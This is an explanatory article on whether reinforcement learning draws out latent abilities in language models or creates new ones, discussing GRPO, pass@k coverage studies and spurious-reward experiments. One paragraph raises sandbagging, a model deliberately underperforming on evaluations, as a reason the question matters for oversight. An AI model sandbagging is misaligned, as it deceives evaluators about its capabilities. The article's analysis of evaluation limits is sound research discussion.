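# Does Reinforcement Learning Elicit Latent Abilities in Language Models or Create New Ones, and Why Oversight Depends on the Answer

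## The question and how it is measured

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by scoring its attempts at a task and making the higher-scoring attempts more likely next time. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, now rely on RL for mathematics, programming and other work that a computer can check. The gains are large. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that RL alone raised one of its models' scores from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students.

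Researchers disagree about what a jump like that consists of. The model may have learned to solve problems that it couldn't solve before, or it may already have been able to solve most of them occasionally, and RL made it do so regularly. On the second view, RL is a form of elicitation, which means drawing out a latent ability, one that the model already has but rarely or never shows in ordinary use.

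DeepSeek's researchers have given support to both answers. *DeepSeek-R1* describes habits such as checking a result or trying another approach as emerging during RL without being taught. A year earlier, for *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the researchers sampled many answers per problem from a smaller model, before and after RL. RL made the most common answer correct more often, but it did not raise the chance that at least one answer was correct. They tentatively concluded that RL had promoted correct answers the model was already producing, without improving its underlying abilities. They also suspected that their set-up might have contributed to this result, because they had trained only on questions from an earlier stage of training and had used a basic method to sample answers.

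### From pretraining to RL

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the text before it.

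Developers first pretrain a model by adjusting its parameters, often billions of numbers, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of mathematics and code, but it has been trained to continue text rather than answer questions, so its replies are often badly formatted or irrelevant.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually follows. Developers supply example answers and train the model to raise the probability of every token in them. Because those answers come from outside the model, SFT can push it towards text it would almost never have written. SFT on examples written by a stronger model is called distillation.

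In RL the model writes the answers itself, and training only makes them more or less likely. Most of the dispute comes from this difference from SFT, because RL can only reinforce what the model has already produced. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check decides the reward, for example by comparing the final answer with a known one or running a program against unit tests. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, point out that such checks let developers score huge numbers of answers without a person reading each one, but that creative writing and many open-ended questions have no comparable check. An older method, RL from human feedback, bases its scores on people's preferences, usually through a second model trained to predict them. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*,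 consider it good for making models helpful and harmless but badly suited to reasoning in many steps. They also describe a drawback of rewarding only outcomes, which is that the model gets a single score at the end of the answer, with no indication of which step earned it.

"Before RL" can refer to a base model or to one that has already been fine-tuned. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a base model. Its main model, DeepSeek-R1, went through SFT on thousands of examples, then RL, then more SFT, then RL again. A comparison therefore has to name its starting model, the model from which the RL run begins. If the starting model has already been trained to imitate a stronger one, it may have learned a good deal that it didn't learn in pretraining.

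### One step of GRPO

Many experiments on this question use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, called rollouts; in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training the group had 16. The checker gives each rollout a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each rollout then gets an advantage, a number for how much better it did than its own group:

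advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers that of rollouts with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. GRPO also removes the incentive to move any token's probability very far in a single update, and it penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek gave this penalty a small weight when training R1-Zero and replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps, so the penalty could have done little to keep the model near its starting point.

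Suppose 8 of 16 rollouts are right. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If only one is right, it gets about +3.9 and each of the other fifteen gets about −0.26. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this to the division by the standard deviation, which enlarges advantages in groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. According to *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), the advantage of a correct rollout grows as √((1 − p)/p), where p is the success rate, so it increases without limit as p falls towards zero. A rare success is therefore strongly reinforced. Because all tokens of an answer share one advantage, any bad reasoning that led to the right number is reinforced too.

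Now suppose all 16 are wrong. Every reward is 0, so the mean is 0 and every advantage is 0. (Implementations add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The problem contributes nothing to the update except perhaps through the drift penalty. The same happens when all 16 are right, though the model then has little left to learn from the problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, says that the model learns only from groups whose attempts earn different rewards. Partial credit would create such differences by rating some failed answers above others. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward included a component for correct formatting, so wrong answers could still earn different rewards, but only because of their formatting.

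If each rollout succeeds with probability p, a group of G rollouts contains no success with probability (1 − p)^G. For groups of 16, *I-SDPO* (2026) puts this at 18.5% when p is 10% and 2.8% when p is 20%. For harder problems, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) finds that 92.3% of groups of 8 contain no success when p is 1%, and 98.4% when p is 0.2%.

For example, if a model has a 0.001 probability of answering a problem correctly on each attempt, a training group of 16 samples will contain a correct answer about 1.6% of the time. A test with 1,024 samples will contain one about 64% of the time. Testing can therefore show that the model is able to solve the problem, even though a training run may never sample the solution. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run made about 1.6 passes through its questions with 16 rollouts each, or roughly 26 rollouts per question on average.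 If the probability stayed at 0.001, the chance of at least one success in 26 rollouts would be below 3%.

However, the success rate on this problem can change when the model trains on easier ones, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. Those updates might lower the rate, or they might raise it from 0.1% to 5%, at which point more than half of all groups of 16 would contain a success and the model would begin to learn from this problem directly. The no-signal result holds for one problem at one step. It does not prove that a long run over problems of mixed difficulty leaves the success rates on the hardest ones unchanged.

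Two papers provide some evidence of how much this matters in practice. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked the share of problems with all-wrong groups across training checkpoints and found a strong negative correlation with performance (r = −0.86). However, a better model fails fewer problems anyway, so the correlation would appear even if all-wrong groups did no harm. *Max Out GRPO Signal* provides more direct evidence. On its set of hard problems, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 attempts. When the model was given the opening of a reference solution and had to finish it, it succeeded on many of the remaining problems, which made them usable for training.

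### Counting attempts with pass@k

Both views of RL predict that it raises ordinary accuracy, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish them. Researchers usually let the model attempt each problem many times and measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k can be much higher. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early programming model, on 164 short programming tasks. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample per task and 70.2% with a hundred.

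If the success rate p on a problem were known, pass@k would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. In practice researchers draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that are correct. Putting c/n in place of p gives a biased estimate. Chen and colleagues use this one instead:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of selections of k samples that contain only wrong answers, so the whole expression is the share that contain at least one right answer. With 4 samples of which 1 is correct, there are 6 ways to pick 2, and 3 of them miss the correct one, so pass@2 is 50%. The naive formula gives 1 − 0.75², or about 44%. On average, it underestimates pass@k for any k above 1.

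Coverage is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k samples. If RL raises pass@1 without raising coverage, it has sharpened the model. If coverage rises, RL has expanded the model, which can now solve problems that the starting model could not solve in the same number of samples. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison central to the debate. It reported a third outcome, in which RL-trained models solved more problems than their starting models at small k but fewer at large k.

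That may sound impossible, but the arithmetic is simple. Take another invented case, a test of two problems.

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 5% | 5% | about 99.9% |
| Same model after RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The RL version scores nine times as high as the base model on ordinary accuracy. The base model overtakes it at 14 attempts, and with 128 attempts the base model almost always solves both problems, while the RL version still solves only one.

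With unlimited samples, RL whose rewards all favour correct answers would not lower a success rate. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) analyses an idealised form of RL that reweights a model's answers by their reward. It multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a problem by the same factor, never less than one, so pass@k cannot fall at any k. In one of the paper's examples, the chance of a correct answer rises from 10% to 50%. Zhou starts from the same ideal and attributes the declines seen in practice to small groups of sampled answers. A hard problem goes through many groups with no correct answer, and these do nothing to make correct answers more likely. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems make the model's output less varied, and the rare correct answer may vanish before any group has contained it. This is plausible, but Zhou's formal result assumes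 that the model's output concentrates on one kind of answer and calculates the resulting harm, without deriving that concentration from GRPO.

Coverage is also a net figure, so it can hide both gains and losses. Wu and colleagues compared a small model with its RL-trained version on 3,404 questions, drawing thousands of samples per question from each. Both versions solved 2,400 of the questions. The original alone solved another 163 and the RL-trained version alone solved 36, so coverage fell overall despite some real gains.

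When k is large, guessing can inflate pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve about 64% of the problems at pass@1024. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They read some of the reasoning by hand and also tested on programming tasks, where guesses rarely pass all the unit tests. Sampling settings also affect the results. Chen and colleagues found that one model did best at pass@1 with little randomness in sampling, and at pass@100 with much more. Answer format matters too. Wu and colleagues had to correct the format of many answers from a starting model, such as fractions in the wrong notation, before the checker would accept them. Without those corrections, some of RL's apparent gain would have come from better formatting.

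Pass@k also does not measure usefulness, because a correct answer among the k helps a user only if someone can recognise it. That is easy with unit tests but hard with a thousand competing essays. This limitation does not matter when the question is what a model can do, but pass@1 is usually a better measure of what a user will get from it.

### Three meanings of "new"

People mean different things when they ask whether RL creates new abilities. In the strictest sense, an ability is new if the model now gives answers that previously had a probability of exactly zero. In the original version of their paper, Wu and colleagues prove that RLVR cannot do this, because it learns only from answers the model has sampled, and a model never samples an answer with zero probability. The proof is sound but, as they recognise, it applies to almost no real cases. Language models compute token probabilities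 with the softmax function, which gives every token a probability above zero, so every finite answer has some probability from the start. Exact zeros do arise from test or training settings outside the model, for instance when the sampling program discards unlikely tokens or cuts answers off at a maximum length, but those settings can be changed.

A model can have a nonzero chance of producing a correct solution without being able to solve the problem in any useful sense. If any nonzero chance counted as an ability, no ability would ever be new. Yue and colleagues point out that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of tries. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible texts of 100 tokens.

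A more useful definition of a new answer is one that the starting model produced too rarely for it to appear in any practical number of samples. Wu and colleagues set a threshold probability, such as 1 in 10,000, and check which correct answers RL raises above it or drops below it. Whether an answer counts as new then depends on the threshold. In one of their tasks, the model must colour a 20-point network so that no two linked points share a colour. The starting model solved none of these puzzles in one attempt, about 19% within 64 attempts and 90% within 4,096. After RL, the model solved 88% on the first attempt and all of them within 8. A researcher who stopped at 64 samples would therefore report a large expansion, even though 4,096 samples would show mostly sharpening. Even 8,192 failures in a row show only, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 1 in 2,700.

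The remaining meaning concerns procedures. A model may perform every step of a task some of the time yet rarely complete the whole task. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, independently of the others. It then completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it completes the task about 35% of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest something like this as one possible source of the gains they saw on network colouring and two other puzzles, but they did not test this hypothesis. Whether the result counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined, since the model could already perform each step but could not reliably combine them. Pass@k cannot settle the question because it counts correct answers without measuring how the model reached them. A better test would establish which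 steps the starting model can perform, then check whether the trained model combines them on problems unlike those it trained on.

Almost no answer has zero probability under the base model, so the dispute is about how many attempts the model can need for an answer to still count as within reach, and whether the ability to combine familiar steps reliably was already in the model or was learned during reinforcement learning.

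### What depends on the answer

Developers and outside evaluators often test a model and then train it further. If RL only sharpens existing abilities, enough samples from the earlier model should give a rough upper bound on what the later one can do, and a dangerous ability should show up, however rarely, before RL begins. If RL also builds procedures that the earlier model almost never completed, that bound can fail. The same uncertainty affects anyone who trains a model to find out whether it has been sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on an evaluation). If its score rises during training, the model may have had the ability all along or may have learned it from the training.

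## Base and RL-trained models compared over hundreds of attempts

DeepSeek's researchers had seen RL raise accuracy without raising coverage in one fine-tuned model. In April 2025, Yue and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, tested whether the pattern was general. They compared language models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL-trained versions did better with one attempt or a few, but the original models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts and then solved more problems. They concluded that current RLVR helps a model find correct answers in fewer samples but does not extend what its base model could already do. Their paper was a runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference.

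### Models, tasks and settings

For mathematics, the researchers mainly used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They added an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta to check that the effect was not limited to Qwen. Most of the RL-trained versions came from other groups, chiefly the SimpleRLZoo project, which had applied GRPO directly to base models and rewarded only correct answers. For code and images, RL applied directly to a base model tends to be unstable, so the researchers started with models that had already been fine-tuned.

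Both versions of a model received the same prompt, without worked examples. Testers often include examples to keep a base model's answers on track, but they might also have improved its reasoning. Answers were limited to 16,384 tokens, and such limits can affect the comparison. The sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, was 0.6. At temperatures above 1.0, the base model became less coherent and its score fell, while the RL-trained model's score changed little.

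On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version within 128 attempts. Two other RL-trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, started nearly 30% ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 but fell behind as the number of attempts grew large. Results on programming and visual problems followed much the same pattern.

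### A run of 450 steps

The authors also trained a model themselves, which let them track how coverage changed. They split Omni-MATH's olympiad-level problems into 2,000 for training and 821 for testing, and also tested on the easier MATH500 benchmark. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with GRPO, using 8 rollouts per problem and no penalty for drifting from the base model. Figures below are percentages.

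| | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| Step 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| Step 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| Step 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

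Over the whole run, accuracy on the training problems more than quadrupled while coverage fell on all three sets. By step 150, the model had already made most of its eventual gain in accuracy on the test problems and had lost only 0.8 points of coverage there, about 7 of 821 problems. Its coverage on MATH500 had risen slightly. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy rose by another 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 on the test problems, and test coverage fell by another 4.4 points, about 36 problems. At 128 problems per step, the model had by then gone through its 2,000 training problems about 29 times. Most of the loss therefore came while the model was mainly getting better at problems it had already seen many times.

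A comparison of six RL algorithms on the same problems supports this reading. It uses GRPO's scores from step 150. At 256 attempts, three of the six algorithms scored slightly above the base model on the test problems, by at most 0.6 points, and all six scored slightly above it on MATH500. Margins of a few problems don't show that RL expanded the models' abilities, but they don't fit well with the paper's statement that base models surpass RL-trained ones on every benchmark. The algorithms also left a lot of room for sharpening, since each one's pass@1 on the test problems stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

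None of three changes to the settings prevented the loss. Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 improved coverage a little, but the base model still came out ahead. Oddly, a small penalty for drifting from the base model made things worse. RL also makes a model's answers less varied, but raising the RL-trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's recovered only part of the difference.

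### Which problems each model solved

Yue and colleagues looked beyond average scores and listed the problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a published excerpt from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 23 problems and the RL-trained model solved 20. Four of these problems were solved only by the starting model, and one only by the RL-trained model.

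Such lists depend on how many attempts the tester allows. The developers of another RL-trained model, AceReason-Nemotron, reported that it solved four AIME 2024 problems that its starting model failed in 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues gave the starting model more attempts and reported on their project page that it solved three of the four problems within 1,024 attempts and the last after 5,120. Random guessing would produce the correct answer to an AIME problem at least once in 5,120 attempts about 99% of the time, but Yue and colleagues published a correct line of reasoning for each problem, so these were not pure guesses.

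The authors also tested whether the RL-trained model's reasoning looked unfamiliar to the base model. They measured perplexity, which for an answer of T tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens)

A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. For two AIME problems, the researchers sampled 16 answers each from the base model and the RL-trained model. The base model's perplexity on the RL-trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range for its own answers, which means those answers were rather predictable to the base model. The researchers took this as evidence that the base model already contained these reasoning paths.

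This is weaker evidence than the lists of solved problems because it covers only two problems and because perplexity is an average over all tokens. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one unusual idea, and the base model gives the token that introduces it a probability of 1 in 10,000. That token raises the perplexity of the whole solution by less than 1%, yet the base model would almost never generate it. Low perplexity shows that the RL-trained model's text is, on average, likely under the base model, but perplexity would be about as low if RL had taught the model a few decisive steps.

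DeepSeek had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answers from its much larger R1 model. Unlike the RL-trained models, this distilled model stayed clearly above the base model as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues inferred that a stronger teacher can supply reasoning patterns that the student lacks, while RL can only work with what the model produces. The comparison shows that a 7-billion-parameter model can reach wider coverage than RL gave it.

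However, the source of the answers seems to matter more here than the training method. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on answers from DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL-trained version of the same model. The fine-tuned model nearly matched DAPO-Qwen-32B on AIME, on a single attempt and over many. Because DeepSeek's R1 had also gone through a great deal of RL, the distillation result leaves open whether R1's wider abilities came from its size and pretraining or from RL.

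### Lucky guesses

Guessing can inflate pass@k on AIME at the largest values of k, and *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns of the same problem on other tasks with few possible answers. If guessing explains the base model's sharp rise at large k, we can learn little about reasoning from the fact that its curve crosses the RL-trained model's.

Yue and colleagues checked by hand whether the models' correct answers came from valid reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, they took the questions that a model answered correctly in fewer than 5% of attempts and read the reasoning behind every correct answer. The base model had solved 25 such questions and had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. The RL-trained model had one for 23 of 25. For AIME, they first removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. Among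 the hardest of these, the base model had valid reasoning for 5 of 6, excluding one unclear case, and the RL-trained model for 4 of 6. So the base model's successes were mostly real, but the check covered very few problems on AIME, where guessing matters most.

Wen and colleagues addressed the same concern with a metric called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that the model writes out, are correct. Reading hundreds of thousands of answers was impractical, so they used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to judge each one several times. They also inspected by hand some of the cases where the two measures disagreed.

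By ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with DAPO-Qwen-32B, as in the Tsinghua study. By the stricter measure, the base model remained well behind on AIME 2024 and 2025 all the way to 1,024 attempts. The gap was wider on the 2025 contest, which took place after the base model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised its answers.

This result is a serious objection to the claim that RL never raises coverage, but it depends on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that RL may have taught the model to write reasoning in which the judge finds no errors. A base model that skips steps could fail the judge's test even when its idea is right. The measure also showed little difference on MATH500 and no gain from RL on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute the Minerva result to DAPO's training set, which consisted of math problems with whole-number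 answers. They may be right, but the Tsinghua group found a 9% lead for a base model on Minerva, whose free-form questions are hard to guess. Guessing can therefore explain much of the AIME result but not that lead.

Programming is a cleaner test because guesses rarely succeed. Wen and colleagues compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B with the distilled model it started from on six versions of LiveCodeBench. The RL-trained model stayed ahead on most versions up to 1,024 attempts. The Tsinghua group had found the opposite on the same benchmark with different models, so the result seems to depend on how the developers ran the RL.

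Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose a share q of a model's rollouts on a problem contain sound reasoning, which leads to the right answer with probability α, while unsound reasoning does so with a lower probability β. The group's average reward is then qα + (1 − q)β. On average, sound rollouts exceed this by (1 − q)(α − β) and unsound ones fall short of it by q(α − β). For example, if 10% of rollouts are sound, α is 0.9 and β is 0.1, the average reward is 0.18, so sound rollouts earn 0.72 more than the average and unsound ones earn 0.08 less. GRPO therefore favours sound reasoning without anyone checking it, provided that the group contains both right and wrong answers.

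The argument applies only to problems used in training, and the improvement may not carry over to other problems. It also fails where flawed reasoning reliably produces correct answers. After 400 steps of DAPO training, the model answered many of its training questions correctly almost every time, but for the median question the judge accepted the reasoning in only about 70% of the correct answers.

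### Why coverage falls

Two papers from 2026 try to explain why RL makes a model lose problems it could once solve. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute this to continued training on problems the model has already solved. If p is the success rate on a problem, a small increase in p raises pass@k at a rate of k(1 − p)^(k−1), which for large k shrinks very quickly as p rises. At a success rate of 1 in 8, pass@256 is within about one part in 10^15 of 100%. Further training on that problem can still raise pass@1, but it adds almost nothing to pass@256 and keeps making the model's answers more alike.

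The paper overstates this slightly when it treats a single success in 8 rollouts as proof that a problem is safe. A problem with a 0.5% success rate has about a 4% chance of at least one success in 8 rollouts, yet its pass@256 is only about 72%. The paper's more careful calculation, which allows for such luck, assigns about 97% of the remaining potential for coverage to problems with no success in 8 rollouts and nearly all the rest to problems with one.

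They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the set. Problems that the model solved in at least 7 of 8 rollouts grew from 16% of the training weight to 64%. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and the harder OlympiadBench rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The Tsinghua run also lost coverage late in training while gaining little accuracy.

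Yuan and colleagues then tracked the problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems were no longer solved. Some of these changes are due to chance. A problem with a fixed success rate of 1 in 500 will go unsolved in 256 attempts about 60% of the time, so it can appear to become solvable even if the model hasn't changed.

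In their other experiment, which doesn't depend on tracking single problems, they restricted updates to problems with 0 successes in 8 rollouts. The model trained only on wrong answers, yet its pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks they tested. Ordinary GRPO could not have done this, because it gets no training signal from a group with only wrong answers. They instead gave every wrong answer a reward of −1, which pushed the model away from its failed attempts. Because probabilities sum to one, the probability those answers lose goes to other answers, some of which may be correct.

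A method built on this idea, Bayesian Boundary Gating, gives most of the training weight to problems that could still add to coverage. It matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on three benchmarks. On AIME 2025 it reached 63.3%, compared with 53.3% for the base model and 46.7% for GRPO. That contest has only 30 problems, so these scores correspond to 19, 16 and 14 problems solved. Its pass@1 was usually a little lower than GRPO's. Stopping another method after 5 epochs also preserved much of the coverage that it lost by epoch 20.

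Zhou focuses on hard problems that the model solves only occasionally. In a simplified mathematical model, the base model answers correctly with probability w, and training eventually makes it give only one kind of answer. If w is above some threshold, the trained model solves the problem every time. Below the threshold, it always gives the same kind of wrong answer, and pass@k falls from 1 − (1 − w)^k to zero. If a problem with a 2% success rate is below the threshold, the base model solves it about 99% of the time within 256 attempts, but the trained model never does.

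This account predicts that the losses fall mostly on problems with base success rates between about 0.2% and 10%, where correct answers are rare enough for training to miss but common enough for repeated sampling to find. Zhou reports experiments that agree, but they are hard to rely on because the paper counts about 654 lost problems in this range and only about 201 overall, without making clear how the two figures are related. The argument is useful mainly as a prediction for others to test.

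The two explanations are compatible, because both attribute the damage to updates on easier problems that also change the model's behaviour on harder ones. For problems with no successes, Zhou would hold the model close to its base version to protect rare correct answers, whereas the overtraining paper reports a gain from pushing the model away from its wrong answers. On either account, the model may have learned something new even if its pass@256 falls, and choosing different training problems or stopping earlier could change the balance of gains and losses.

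### Other tasks and larger models

Yue and colleagues argued that RL struggles to expand a model's abilities because the number of possible texts is vastly greater than the number of positions in Go, where RL did discover new strategies. They did not claim that such expansion is impossible. Pretraining makes the search feasible by steering the model towards sensible text, but it also keeps the model close to what it already knows. They estimated that RL with millions of samples might find an answer the model gives once in 10,000 or 100,000 attempts, but would be very unlikely to find one it gives once in 10 billion. They suggested that larger training runs, better exploration and tasks that take several turns might help.

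Several later experiments did raise coverage:

- *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that models trained on tasks with several turns stayed ahead of their starting models as the number of attempts grew. This held for three RL algorithms and several kinds of model.
- *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher pass@256 from a curriculum built around the edge of what the model can solve, where ordinary RLVR gained little or lost ground.
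- *AuXSpec* (2026) covers a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications for programs. Within 256 attempts, the RL-trained version solved 96.3% of the test problems and its fine-tuned starting model 85.7%. RL added 33 problems and lost one.

The type of starting model doesn't consistently predict whether RL raises or lowers coverage. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), RL applied directly to a pretrained model raised pass@32, while RL after supervised fine-tuning lowered it. But the Tsinghua group saw coverage fall after RL on base models, and the *AuXSpec* model gained coverage from RL after fine-tuning. The task and training problems probably matter at least as much.

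The original evidence was also limited in scale. The paper's models had at most 32 billion parameters, and its RL runs lasted hundreds of steps on fairly narrow sets of problems. The Decoder, a technology news site, quoted the AI researcher Nathan Lambert as objecting that RL cannot scale on such narrow training sets. At NeurIPS, Yue and colleagues extended their comparison to 72 billion parameters and reported a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, a stronger reasoning model from the French company Mistral. They said their conclusion still held.

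A much larger experiment had more mixed results. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), from Renmin University of China, the Chinese company Ant Group and elsewhere, applied RL to a base model with a trillion parameters. The share of problems the model could solve within 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. The researchers call these phases "discovery" and "sharpening". They describe the first as unlocking dormant pathways, so they don't claim that RL created the gain in coverage from nothing.

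By late 2026 frontier models were proving open mathematical conjectures, but this does not settle whether RL creates new abilities, because the base models could already have had a small chance of producing those proofs. Frontier developers also combine RL with other training. The Decoder reported that Yue expected OpenAI's models to have had extra fine-tuning on reasoning and distillation, which his study of RL on base models left out.

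Isolating RL's contribution to a frontier model would require sampling the model many times before and after RL, on problems hard enough that neither version solves them all. Outsiders cannot do this with closed models because the developers keep the base versions private. DeepSeek's weights are public, and Yue and colleagues said in 2025 that they were working on a comparison of DeepSeek-V3-Base with R1-Zero. Unless the leading developers publish such comparisons of their own models, evaluators who treat a frontier base model's score over many attempts as a ceiling on what RL could later produce are extrapolating from smaller models. Some of those smaller models have exceeded their base versions' ceilings after RL.

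## Gains from random rewards, single examples and better sampling

Sampling a base model hundreds of times shows which problems it can solve without RL. Another way to look for latent ability is to run RL with rewards assigned at random, regardless of whether the answers are correct. If the model still improves, the rewards can't have taught it how to solve the problems, so it probably had the ability already. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment in *Spurious Rewards* and found large gains in some models and almost none in others.

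### Five ways to reward an answer

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, using GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem. They varied only the reward rule. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH500 problems. The table gives the model's improvement after 300 steps.

| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain on MATH500, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
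| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
| Wrong | A particular wrong answer that the untrained model favoured | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer written inside a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. GRPO computes advantages relative to the group, so random rewards push a correct answer down as often as up. The gain therefore didn't arise because most of the rewarded answers happened to be right. It also appeared when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or 0.1%, but not when it was zero.

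The gains from rewarding wrong answers are less strange. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reasoning behind them was mostly sound, and that a model must produce a readable final answer to match any label.

On AIME 2024, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each added about 10 points, while rewards for correct answers added 15. On AIME 2025, whose questions came out after the models' training data was collected, rewards for correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other reward rules changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

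The team then repeated the training on eight more models. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved under every reward rule except the random one. Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data is public, mostly stayed the same or got worse under random and wrong rewards. The two OLMo models improved significantly only when the rewards were correct.

### How noise can strengthen a habit

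Shao and colleagues looked for something that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already did and that training might have made more common. In 65% of its MATH500 answers, the model wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it had no way to run the code. Asked for the distance between two points, it wrote a short program, then made up the program's output, correct to many decimal places, and converted that into the exact answer. It was right in 60.9% of the answers that contained code and in 28% of the others. (A table in the paper gives 35% for the others, but only 28% fits the overall score of 49.4%.)

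Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to 95.6%. Averaged over the reward rules, 58% of the model's improvement came from problems on which it had switched from words to code. Starting every answer with a sentence saying it would use Python produced the same switch without any training and raised the score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence cut the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 36.8% to 15.2%. A fine-tuned OLMo model already wrote code in 98% of its answers but did better without it, so more code would not have helped.

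Code explains only part of the gains. When the researchers rewarded only answers that contained no Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the wrong-answer reward still raised MATH500 scores as much as before. They suspect that training also strengthened other useful behaviors, such as not repeating text.

Shao and colleagues attribute the remaining effect of random rewards to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move. Without clipping, the upward and downward pushes from random rewards should cancel. In their set-up, GRPO made eight updates from each batch of rollouts. Once an update had raised a token's probability above 1.2 times its original value, clipping removed further upward pushes but kept downward ones. Below 0.8 times the original value, it removed downward pushes and kept upward ones.

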